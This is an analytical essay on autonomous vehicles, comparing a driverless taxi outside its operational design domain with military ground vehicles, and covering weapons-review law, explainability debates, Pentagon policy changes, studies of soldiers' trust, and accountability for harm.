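A vehicle's stated operational design domain (ODD) can be evidence against its maker if the vehicle also works outside it. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that a jury could find Autopilot defective because drivers could switch it on where it wasn't designed to work. An authorised taxi that drove itself onto a motorway outside its ODD would raise the same problem, with no driver to share the fault.

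British authorisation protects the user-in-charge most clearly. It exposes the company by naming it in advance, and the company's safety case can later show what it foresaw. If the company disclosed the risk from low sun and the government authorised the taxi anyway, it would be harder to blame the company alone for the cyclist's injury. Ministers would have to answer for accepting the risk, but the cyclist's claim for compensation would still be against the insurer.

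## Military ground vehicles

Armies want autonomous land vehicles mainly so that soldiers don't have to drive where an enemy can kill them. A driverless lorry carrying ammunition does much the same job as one carrying civilian freight, but enemies try to destroy it. Some military vehicles also carry weapons, and those that drive themselves may or may not also select targets.

### Driving and the use of force

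*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) defines autonomous weapons as weapon systems that can select and engage targets without human intervention, a definition that both the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Pentagon accept. The definition doesn't depend on how the vehicle carrying the weapon moves. An armed vehicle might drive itself to a hilltop, where a soldier takes over by radio, aims the gun and fires. That vehicle drives autonomously but isn't an autonomous weapon. A vehicle whose gun shoots down approaching drones by itself is an autonomous weapon even if a soldier steers it by radio.

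A driving error can still lead to an error in the use of force. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an essay on the ethics of such weapons, suggests that an army might permissibly send an autonomous weapon to clear an enemy trench without direct human oversight, as long as it operates only in the trench and for a short time. If the vehicle carrying the weapon drove into a village by mistake, the reason for permitting it would no longer hold.

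Armies are testing self-driving vehicles for supply, reconnaissance and casualty evacuation. *The Road Ahead Is Unmanned* (Luber and Navas, 2025) describes the main American programmes as of July 2025.

| Programme | Task | Status in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| S-MET "robotic mule" | Carries 1,000 pounds for an infantry squad | 16 delivered in 2022, second phase under way |
| Autonomous Transport Vehicle System | Makes existing supply lorries drive themselves | Two companies building prototypes |
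| Robotic Combat Vehicle | Scouts ahead and guards the flanks of crewed vehicles | Army chose a design in March 2025 and paused the programme in May |
| ROGUE Fires | Carries an anti-ship missile launcher for the Marine Corps | In production |

Luber and Navas count a vehicle as autonomous if it does even some of its work without direct human input, so a lorry that follows a human-driven lorry qualifies. If someone monitors the following lorry throughout, it isn't an autonomous land vehicle in the stricter sense. In Ukraine, uncrewed ground vehicles carry supplies forward and wounded soldiers back, but soldiers mostly drive them by remote control.

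The American programmes are speeding up. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, created Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the Army followed a day later with plans to field autonomous combat vehicles, reconnaissance systems and obstacle-breaching machines by the 2028 financial year. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command was still a proposal in early December, when the project's leaders set near-term deadlines for it.

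### Monkhouse's comparison

Helen Monkhouse is the chief engineer for functional safety at HORIBA MIRA, the consultancy that advised the Department for Transport. In *Automotive and defence can learn from each other*, she compares civil and military vehicles on several points but leaves aside lethal force, which she expects humans to keep overseeing for the foreseeable future.

People who use military vehicles have usually had extensive training, whereas anyone can get into a driverless taxi. Training makes it easier to give a crew an accurate idea of what their vehicle can do, but it doesn't help a farmer who meets the vehicle on a village road. The farmer is in the same position as a pedestrian in San Francisco, except that the farmer may never have heard of driverless vehicles.

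Monkhouse also thinks that military vehicles mostly work in simpler surroundings than a busy city, although they may come under attack. But armies also fight in cities, and Luber and Navas report that driving off-road remains harder for machines than driving on roads, despite significant progress. An off-road vehicle has no lane markings to follow, and it has to tell tall grass, which it can drive through, from a wall.

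Clear traffic rules give drivers on civilian roads time to make safe decisions. A military scout vehicle that comes under fire may have to respond in a split second, but a military lorry on a supply run at night may have as much time as a civilian lorry.

Car makers have traditionally had to show that a vehicle performs well enough in tests, while authorities in highly regulated industries also scrutinise how engineers achieved the results and how they will maintain them. Monkhouse's example of a highly regulated industry is aerospace, so the comparison doesn't establish how armies approve ground vehicles. The difference is also shrinking, since the new UN regulation requires audits of a car maker's safety management.

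Finally, she expects people to accept military AI that saves lives on the battlefield, even if some risk remains. Their acceptance probably depends on whose lives it saves. An autonomous lorry removes the risk to its driver but may increase the risk to people living along its route.

### Predictable to soldiers but not to the enemy

Soldiers who work beside a vehicle have to anticipate its actions at least as well as pedestrians do. *This is my robot* (Yurkovich, McGuire and colleagues, 2020) quotes a definition from research on human-robot teams, under which a teammate's actions should be predictable enough for others to rely on them when planning their own. For example, a squad that crosses a street behind an armed vehicle needs to know that the vehicle won't suddenly reverse.

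An enemy can also learn and exploit a vehicle's predictable behavior. A taxi that always yields to pedestrians may be delayed by people who take advantage of it, but attackers could stop a supply convoy by putting a person or a dummy in the road, and then destroy the convoy. Engineers could program the convoy not to stop in dangerous areas, but it would then run over civilians who expected it to stop.

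An army can more safely make the route and timing unpredictable. Suppose a convoy can take a fast road or a slow one, and the enemy has enough fighters to ambush only one of them. An ambush costs the convoy $L$, and the slow road costs $c$ in delay, which is less than $L$. If the convoy takes the fast road with probability $p$, its expected loss is

$$pL + (1-p)c \quad \text{if the enemy waits on the fast road}$$

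$$(1-p)(L+c) \quad \text{if the enemy waits on the slow road}$$

The enemy will choose whichever expected loss is larger, so the convoy does best by making the two equal, which happens when $p = 1/2$. If $L$ is 20 and $c$ is 1, the convoy's expected loss is then 10.5, compared with 20 if it always takes the fast road and the enemy knows this. The convoy should therefore choose between the roads at random, even though one is worse.

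An unpredictable route doesn't have to surprise the vehicle's own side, because the vehicle can send the route to nearby units in code. Visible signals are more of a problem, because an enemy sniper can also see a lamp that warns soldiers the vehicle is about to move.

An enemy can also change the conditions in which the vehicle drives, for instance with smoke, decoys or radio jamming. Suppose a vehicle fails in one test scene in 100,000 because its software classifies a certain pattern of netting as open road. On civilian roads that failure would stay rare, because nobody would cause it deliberately. An enemy who found out could hang the netting across every bridge, and every vehicle with the same software would fail there. Enemy engineers with a captured vehicle could search for such faults in a simulator. A good safety record on civilian roads is therefore weak evidence of how a vehicle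 will perform against an enemy.

Wood discusses an example from a United Nations report, a drone that maps a network of tunnels by itself. Its operators can't know what it will do because they don't know what it will find. Wood replies that the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels, and that what matters is whether people can predict how the drone will respond to a given situation. This reply is good for tunnels but weaker where an opponent can look for situations nobody thought to test.

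A predictable weapon can still be unlawful to use. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* describes missiles that reliably home in on the strongest source of radio waves but generally can't tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter. If soldiers fire one where both are present and it hits the transmitter, the missile has worked as designed, but the soldiers have used it negligently.

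### Do soldiers need explanations?

Wood is sceptical that explanations help soldiers much. Many autonomous weapons, such as those missiles, contain no AI and follow simple rules, so there is little to explain. Others contain AI simple enough to understand. The argument therefore concerns opaque systems and depends on how closely a human supervises them.

If nobody supervises the system while it operates, nobody can read its explanations. Reviewing them beforehand won't help much either, because the system's decisions will depend on details such as lighting and the angle of approach. A list of cases short enough to use would leave out some that matter.

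If a human can intervene, an explanation might help, but it might also mislead. Wood cites an image classifier that produced two heat maps for the same picture of a dog, one showing the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. The two maps looked almost the same. A soldier with two seconds to decide would not notice such a flaw, and a fuller explanation would take too long to read.

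Wood also worries about how armies would respond to explainable systems. Commanders might treat explainability as a formality, or assume that soldiers trained on one system could operate another because both are explainable. He would rather have soldiers train for a long time with the specific system they will use, as handlers do with combat dogs. A handler can't say exactly why a dog behaves as it does but can learn when to rely on it.

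As with civilian vehicles, he does think explanations help engineers improve a system or find out why it made a mistake.

Some of Wood's reassurances about opaque AI don't apply to ground vehicles. He considers it fairly unobjectionable in dogfights between fighter jets, where targeting mistakes are unlikely. Ground vehicles move among civilians, abandoned cars and soldiers trying to surrender, so mistakes are much more likely. Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith and set their weapons to avoid false targets. Without that assumption, outsiders have more reason to want explanations they can check.

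*'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by the campaign group Article 36, sets a more demanding standard. The group uses "explicability" to mean the ethical principle that people should be able to understand a technology's inner workings. If nobody can explain how a weapon works, people can't reliably predict what it will do or hold anyone properly accountable for the result. The group points out that civilian law already requires automated data processing to be explained, including to people it harms. A similar legal requirement for weapons would prohibit some kinds of system outright, give officials something to check during development, and help courts judge how soldiers used a weapon.

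Wood and Article 36 disagree less than they seem to, because Wood is mainly concerned with soldiers in combat and Article 36 with the officials and judges who examine a weapon before or after its use. A soldier could do without an explanation that a court needs. But Wood, unlike Article 36, would allow a system that nobody can fully explain if its users can predict it well enough. A legal requirement for explanations would also have to specify that they be faithful, or a manufacturer could satisfy it with text that is merely plausible.

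### Weapons reviews and military approval

The campaign group takes its name from Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The article requires a state that develops or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol binds Britain but not the United States, which reviews new weapons under its own rules. A reviewer might conclude that an autonomous gun is lawful against drones over open ground but not against vehicles in a town. Such a finding would resemble an approval for a stated domain, but it would concern the law of war, not how well the vehicle drives.

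The main American rule on autonomy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use in the field, but not unarmed vehicles such as self-driving supply lorries. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't require a human to approve each shot. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

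Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to guide officials through it, but no major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the revision didn't radically change the policy, and considered it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

The directive may have changed again. President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordering a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but it isn't clear whether the Pentagon met it. The White House's summary of the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls for systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable" and for clear lines of accountability.

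Other American documents point towards faster approval and less human control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine from April 2026 in which AI would start actions while humans monitor it, and in which future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the Pentagon's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. Given the doctrine, Monkhouse's expectation that humans will keep overseeing lethal force seems less likely to hold.

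JSP 936 is Britain's policy on dependable AI in defence. The Ministry of Defence published it in November 2024, and it binds the ministry's staff but isn't law. It covers AI in general, so it would apply even to an unarmed lorry with a learned driving system. Project teams have to assess the system's risks in its intended use and show how they are meeting the ministry's ethical principles, one of which is that the relevant people understand the system well enough. A weapon still needs a separate legal review.

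A memo on counter-drone weapons shows how approvals might change under pressure, and the same arguments could apply to ground vehicles. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* explains that the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need, and officials will issue interim approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* reports that Hegseth signed the memo in September 2026 and issued a corrected version in November.

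The memo also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using the weapon. That is reasonable, since soldiers may die while officials deliberate. But it is often hard to tell whether a change to a learned system is material, as it is with updates to a taxi's software.

### Why a battlefield resists a fixed domain

An army may have to keep supplying its soldiers in snow that would allow a taxi company to suspend its service. Suppose wounded soldiers are lying beyond thick smoke, and an autonomous vehicle isn't approved to drive through it. If the vehicle has a one in three chance of getting stuck, and a human driver would have a one in ten chance of being killed, the commander could reasonably send the autonomous vehicle.

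The minimal risk manoeuvre also works badly under fire. A taxi that can't continue safely can usually pull over, but a lorry that stops in view of enemy drones will probably be destroyed, and a patient may die if an evacuation vehicle stops. Driving on with poor sensors might be safer, but engineers can't determine in advance whether it is, because that depends on where the enemy is.

An approval could treat risks to the army's own equipment differently from risks to other people. A commander could then waive a limit on smoke when the vehicle is crossing empty moorland, and record the reason. But she could not waive a limit that keeps an autonomous gun away from villages, because the villagers have no part in her decision.

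The Pentagon has also resisted limits set by its suppliers. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports a policy requiring companies to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. When the AI company Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, Hegseth sought to label it a supply chain risk. The company sued, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The dispute isn't about vehicles, but "any lawful use" is nearly the opposite of an operational design domain (ODD), because it can include uses for which nobody has tested the system.

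### Studies of soldiers' trust

Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, found that troops' trust in autonomous systems was underdeveloped and that researchers had studied it very little. Two American projects have tried to measure this trust.

The larger one belongs to the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), which the Pentagon set up in 2023. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng et al., 2025) describes how an Army laboratory collected data from 114 soldiers at six events.

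| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned attacks with imagined robots of 2030 and 2040 |
| Demonstration | 10 | Watched live fire from four types of drone |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Trained and fought mock battles with new systems |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software |
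| Live fire | 24 | Used an armed drone (18) or an armed four-legged robot (6) |

The researchers wrote a new questionnaire because existing ones didn't deal with battle. They asked soldiers, for instance, whether they would prefer AI or a "battle buddy" for tasks such as covering fire. In a statistical analysis, the answers fell into four groups that didn't fit together as a measure of trust should. One group contained positive questions about trust that counted against the others. The researchers concluded that the questionnaire may not measure trust clearly, partly because some questions were confusing or covered two things at once.

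The live-fire event had the most promising design. Three groups of soldiers used drones that differed in how well they performed, so the researchers could in principle check whether trust followed performance. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users completed a round of practice. The project produced a large archive of recordings, but Mezzacappa and colleagues were still analysing it and reported no results on the soldiers' trust.

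The other project did involve a small ground vehicle. Yurkovich and colleagues recruited 40 Marines to send a robot across a courtyard and into a building. Beforehand, each Marine played a computer game with a virtual version of the robot. One group of 19 believed they were training the robot's behaviour by playing. The other 21 were only learning what an off-the-shelf robot could do. In both groups a hidden researcher drove the real robot, and for the first group he imitated how each Marine had played.

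While the robot worked, the Marines counted blocks on a second screen. The researchers recorded how often the Marines glanced at the robot's camera, assuming that people who trust a machine check it less.

| Measure | "Trained" robot | Off-the-shelf robot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose autonomous mode over remote control | 12 of 19 (63%) | 9 of 21 (43%) |
| Average glances at the robot | 37.2 | 36.6 |
| Trust rating out of 7 | 4.79 | 4.96 |

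None of these differences was statistically significant. Bad weather cut the experiment short, so it could easily have missed a real effect. A rough 95% interval for the 20-point difference in choice runs from 10 points in favour of the off-the-shelf robot to 51 points in favour of the trained one. The Marines who thought they were training the robot did spend about 28% longer on the game, which may show interest more than trust.

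The experiment has other weaknesses. Marines who chose remote control were told it was broken, which may have lowered their trust in the whole system. Because a human drove the robot, the experiment can't show whether anyone's trust matched what an autonomous vehicle could do.

The two projects therefore provide little evidence about autonomous military lorries. Neither tested whether soldiers could predict a vehicle's mistakes or whether explanations helped them do so. An army could test soldiers' predictions fairly cheaply during ordinary exercises by asking drivers to mark on a map where they expect a self-driving lorry to get stuck and then sending it along the route.

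### Who would answer for a harmful act

Suppose an armed vehicle fires on a family's car at a checkpoint. A court can ask what a soldier who aimed and fired knew, but if the vehicle selected the target by itself, that question applies instead to the people who built it, approved it or sent it there.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine doesn't fit machines well, because a vehicle can't commit a crime for which its commander could answer. The commander can still be guilty of her own unlawful attack, for example if she sent the vehicle to the checkpoint knowing that it couldn't tell families from fighters. But war crimes generally require intent, or at least recklessness. If she relied on a careless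 review, she may have broken military rules without committing a war crime, which is the military form of the responsibility gap.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, including with machines, and owes reparation for breaches of the law of war even if no individual is found guilty. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act similarly makes a company responsible for a vehicle's driving. A victim's family would find a state much harder to pursue than a company, though, because they usually can't sue a foreign state in their own courts, and that state's courts are often reluctant to judge combat decisions.

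A supply lorry that runs over a child raises different issues from an attack. The American Foreign Claims Act lets the armed forces compensate people abroad for ordinary accidents but excludes harm caused by combat. If the lorry swerved to avoid a drone, the family and the army might disagree about whether the harm counted as combat-related.

In either case, investigators would need the vehicle's orders as well as the records they would need after a taxi crash. Such evidence is easier to lose in a war. The vehicle may burn or be captured, and jamming or radio silence may have kept it from transmitting its records. An army might even design it to erase its memory on capture so the enemy can't study its software. Encrypting the records would protect them with less risk of destroying evidence, provided the vehicle didn't carry the key.

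Surviving records may be secret because they show the sensors' range and how the army fights. The army is then likely to investigate itself, whereas an independent board investigated the Tempe crash. Investigators with security clearance who don't report to the commander involved could examine the records without making them public, though outsiders would still have to trust the investigators' account.

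### Is existing law enough?

According to Krause, the British government and NATO saw no need in 2021 for a new treaty on autonomous systems. On this view, the law of war already applies to the people who use a weapon, whatever technology it contains. They must distinguish civilians from fighters, and a commander who can't direct a weapon at a military target may not use it. Missiles that home in on radio signals support this view, because the existing rules are enough to condemn soldiers who fire them at the wrong place.

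Critics reply that such rules are hard to enforce when nobody can establish why a weapon fired. For this reason, the advocacy group Article 36 wants the law to require explicability. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that some organisations want a ban and that international discussions have no agreed definition of these weapons. Directive 3000.09 is a weak substitute for a treaty because it is one government's policy and a president can order it rewritten in 90 days.

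If an autonomous vehicle only drives, existing law probably needs little change beyond a reliable way to compensate people the vehicle injures. Autonomous weapons seem to need better rules about evidence, but not about whom soldiers may attack. If a state had to preserve a weapon's records and show them to investigators outside the chain of command, it would find it harder to blame the machine for a decision its officers made.
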